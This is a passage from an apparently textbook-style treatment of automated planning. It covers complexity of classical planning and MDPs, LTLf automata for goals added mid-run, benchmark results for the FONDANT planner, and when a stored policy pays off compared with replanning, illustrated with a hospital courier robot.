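The table's rows measure problem size differently, which makes MDPs seem easier than classical planning. A program that takes time proportional to the number of states is polynomial for an MDP given as a list of states, but exponential for a classical problem given as n facts, because n facts produce 2^n states. If the designer lists the states of the classical problem too, it becomes a directed graph, and a simple search finds the shortest path in polynomial time. When both problems are described in the same way, the MDP is at least as hard, because a classical problem is a special case of an MDP.

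Monitor atoms leave classical planning in PSPACE, but a constraint can still turn an easy problem into a hard one. Bylander shows that planning takes only polynomial time if every action has a single effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false. If the designer adds a rule that p and q must never both be true, the compiler adds the precondition that q is false to any action that makes p true. For a rule such as "report any entry", it adds a monitor atom, which gives some actions a second effect. After either change, Bylander's polynomial-time guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee still holds after a ban that only deletes actions.

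### Automata for rules that arrive later

The number of states in the automaton for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, but De Giacomo and colleagues report that this is rare in practice. Rule 2 needs only two states. Several rules together need more because the planner has to combine their automata. If the hospital has ten wards, each with its own nurse to notify, the combined automaton has 2^10 = 1,024 states. All of them are needed because the robot may still have to notify any subset of the nurses.

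Building the automata is the slowest part of planning, so it helps to keep them. De Giacomo and colleagues study an agent that receives a new goal while it is pursuing an old one. The new strategy must satisfy the old goal counted from the beginning of the run and the new goal counted from now. Suppose the courier can also drive back. It has gone through the ward but not yet reported it when the hospital tells it to return to the pharmacy as well. A fresh automaton for Rule 2 would start in the state *clear*, and the robot would never send its notice, so the planner has to continue from *owed*.

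When a new goal arrives, a planner can rewrite the old formula to describe only what remains to be done, then build a new automaton from it. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but its smallest automaton is never larger than the original's. Alternatively, the planner can store the old automaton and its current state, and build an automaton only for the new goal.

De Giacomo and colleagues compared storing automata with rewriting formulas on 37 tasks, allowing an hour per task on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The agent received a new goal after every action. It added 892 of 1,230 goals with stored automata and 692 with rewritten formulas. In the simplest task, keeping one plant alive, adding a goal took an average of 9 seconds with stored automata and 155 seconds with rewritten formulas, counting only the goals that both methods added.

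Storing automata saves the work of rebuilding them, but the planner still has to build each one once, combine them and solve the result. In two tasks that required the agent to maintain a binary counter with nine or ten bits, neither method finished building even the first automaton. In the largest tasks about a car with flat tyres, both methods added the same number of goals before the combined problem filled the memory.

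### Strong policies in practice

Aminof and colleagues built a planner, FONDANT, that computes strong and best-effort policies and avoids listing every state. It stores a policy as a set of instructions, each with a set of facts, an action and a rank. An instruction applies in any state that contains its facts, and the robot follows the applicable instruction with the lowest rank. The courier's policy for the detour with Rule 2 takes seven instructions, where *clear* means that the robot owes no notice:

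| Rank | Required facts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at(R), *clear* | stop |
| 1 | at(R) | notify |
| 2 | at(W) | move to R |
| 3 | at(C) | move to R |
| 4 | at(B) | move to C |
| 5 | at(A) | move to B |
| 6 | at(P) | move to A |

If the model also includes 20 facts about lights and doors that don't affect the delivery, the number of states grows from eight to more than eight million. The list still has seven instructions, because none of them mentions those facts. But the robot has to search the list for the applicable instruction with the lowest rank instead of looking up a single row.

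This format relies on preconditions and goals that only require facts to be true. An extra true fact never makes a state worse, so FONDANT can represent all solvable states by the smallest sets of facts that make a state solvable. If an action requires the ward to be empty, the designer must add "the ward is empty" as a separate fact, because the format can't express that "the ward is occupied" is false.

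Aminof and colleagues compared FONDANT with two leading planners, PR2 and FOND-SAT, on 213 tasks that have a strong solution. Each planner had 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per task:

| | FONDANT | PR2 | FOND-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 213 | 213 | 204 | 162 |
| Driving with flat tyres on a triangular map, of 40 | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| Air travel, of 15 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Average time on the 204 tasks that FONDANT and PR2 both solved | 0.50 s | 24.1 s | – |
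| Longest time on those tasks | 12.2 s | 802.7 s | – |

FONDANT's large advantage in the averages comes from the triangular maps and a domain with doors, where PR2's time rose steeply with the size of the task. PR2 was faster on average in six of the eight domains, usually by a fraction of a second, because FONDANT spends a fixed amount of time on preparation. A planner can therefore solve hundreds of standard tasks in seconds despite the EXPTIME bound, but the time depends heavily on the domain and the method.

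The tasks were also easier than the originals in one respect, because Aminof and colleagues removed some outcomes, such as a failed attempt to change a tyre. With those outcomes included, only 3 of 15 tasks in one driving domain had a strong solution, and none of the air-travel tasks did. A designer who includes every possible failure in the model may therefore find that no policy can guarantee success, as with the courier under Rule 1.

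When a designer has just added a rule, a proof that no strong solution exists shows that the rule and the task conflict. If the planner runs out of time instead, the designer still doesn't know whether they conflict. On nine tasks with no strong solution, FONDANT took at most 3.8 seconds to prove that none existed. FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine, and PR2 either ran out of time or ruled out only solutions of limited complexity.

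FONDANT also classified 46 of 47 tasks for best-effort planning, against 34 for an earlier tool, BeSyftP. On the 34 tasks that both classified, FONDANT took an average of 0.30 seconds, compared with 75 seconds for BeSyftP. But BeSyftP comes from work on temporal goals in LTLf, and that generality may explain part of the difference.

### Storing a policy or planning again

An agent without a stored policy can follow a plan and compute a new one whenever something unexpected happens. If building the policy takes time B, choosing an action from it takes time q, and computing a new plan takes time r, the policy saves time overall once the agent would have had to plan more than

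```
B / (r − q)
```

times. Suppose the courier's policy takes a minute to compute, a new plan takes half a second, and finding an instruction takes almost no time. The policy then pays for itself after 120 planning calls. A courier that plans at the start of each delivery and again after each slip makes 1.1 calls per delivery on average, so it reaches that number after about 109 deliveries. If it always makes the same delivery, it can store the first plan and compute a new one only when it slips. The policy then takes about 1,190 deliveries to pay for itself.

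These figures are for a fixed goal and fixed rules. A universal plan covers every initial state but only one goal. To send the courier to any of 50 rooms, the designer must compute 50 policies or make the destination part of the state, which multiplies the number of states by 50. A new rule can also invalidate the whole policy, while with a planner the designer only has to add the rule to the next problem. Replanning therefore suits an agent whose tasks change often, and a stored policy suits one that repeats the same task in an unpredictable environment.

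When the planning happens matters as well as how long it takes. A robot that has slipped into the ward stands among sleeping patients while it computes a new plan. Replanning may also come too late, because a classical planner ignores possible slips when it chooses a route. If a slip leads to a place with no exit, no later plan can help. A strong planner would have avoided that route.

The two approaches also combine well. PR2 builds its policies by calling a classical planner repeatedly before execution, so the robot doesn't have to plan on the way. Jonsson and Bäckström describe *incremental planning*, in which an agent starts on the first part of a plan while the planner is still working on the rest. Nilsson suggested in the 1980s that a stored policy could contain the action "plan" for situations it doesn't cover. The courier could use its seven instructions for ordinary deliveries and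 call a planner only when, say, a locked door blocks the corridor. Ginsberg objected that this reduces the universal plan to a way of compressing plans the agent already has. That is true, but such compression is useful for a robot with little memory and little time to respond.
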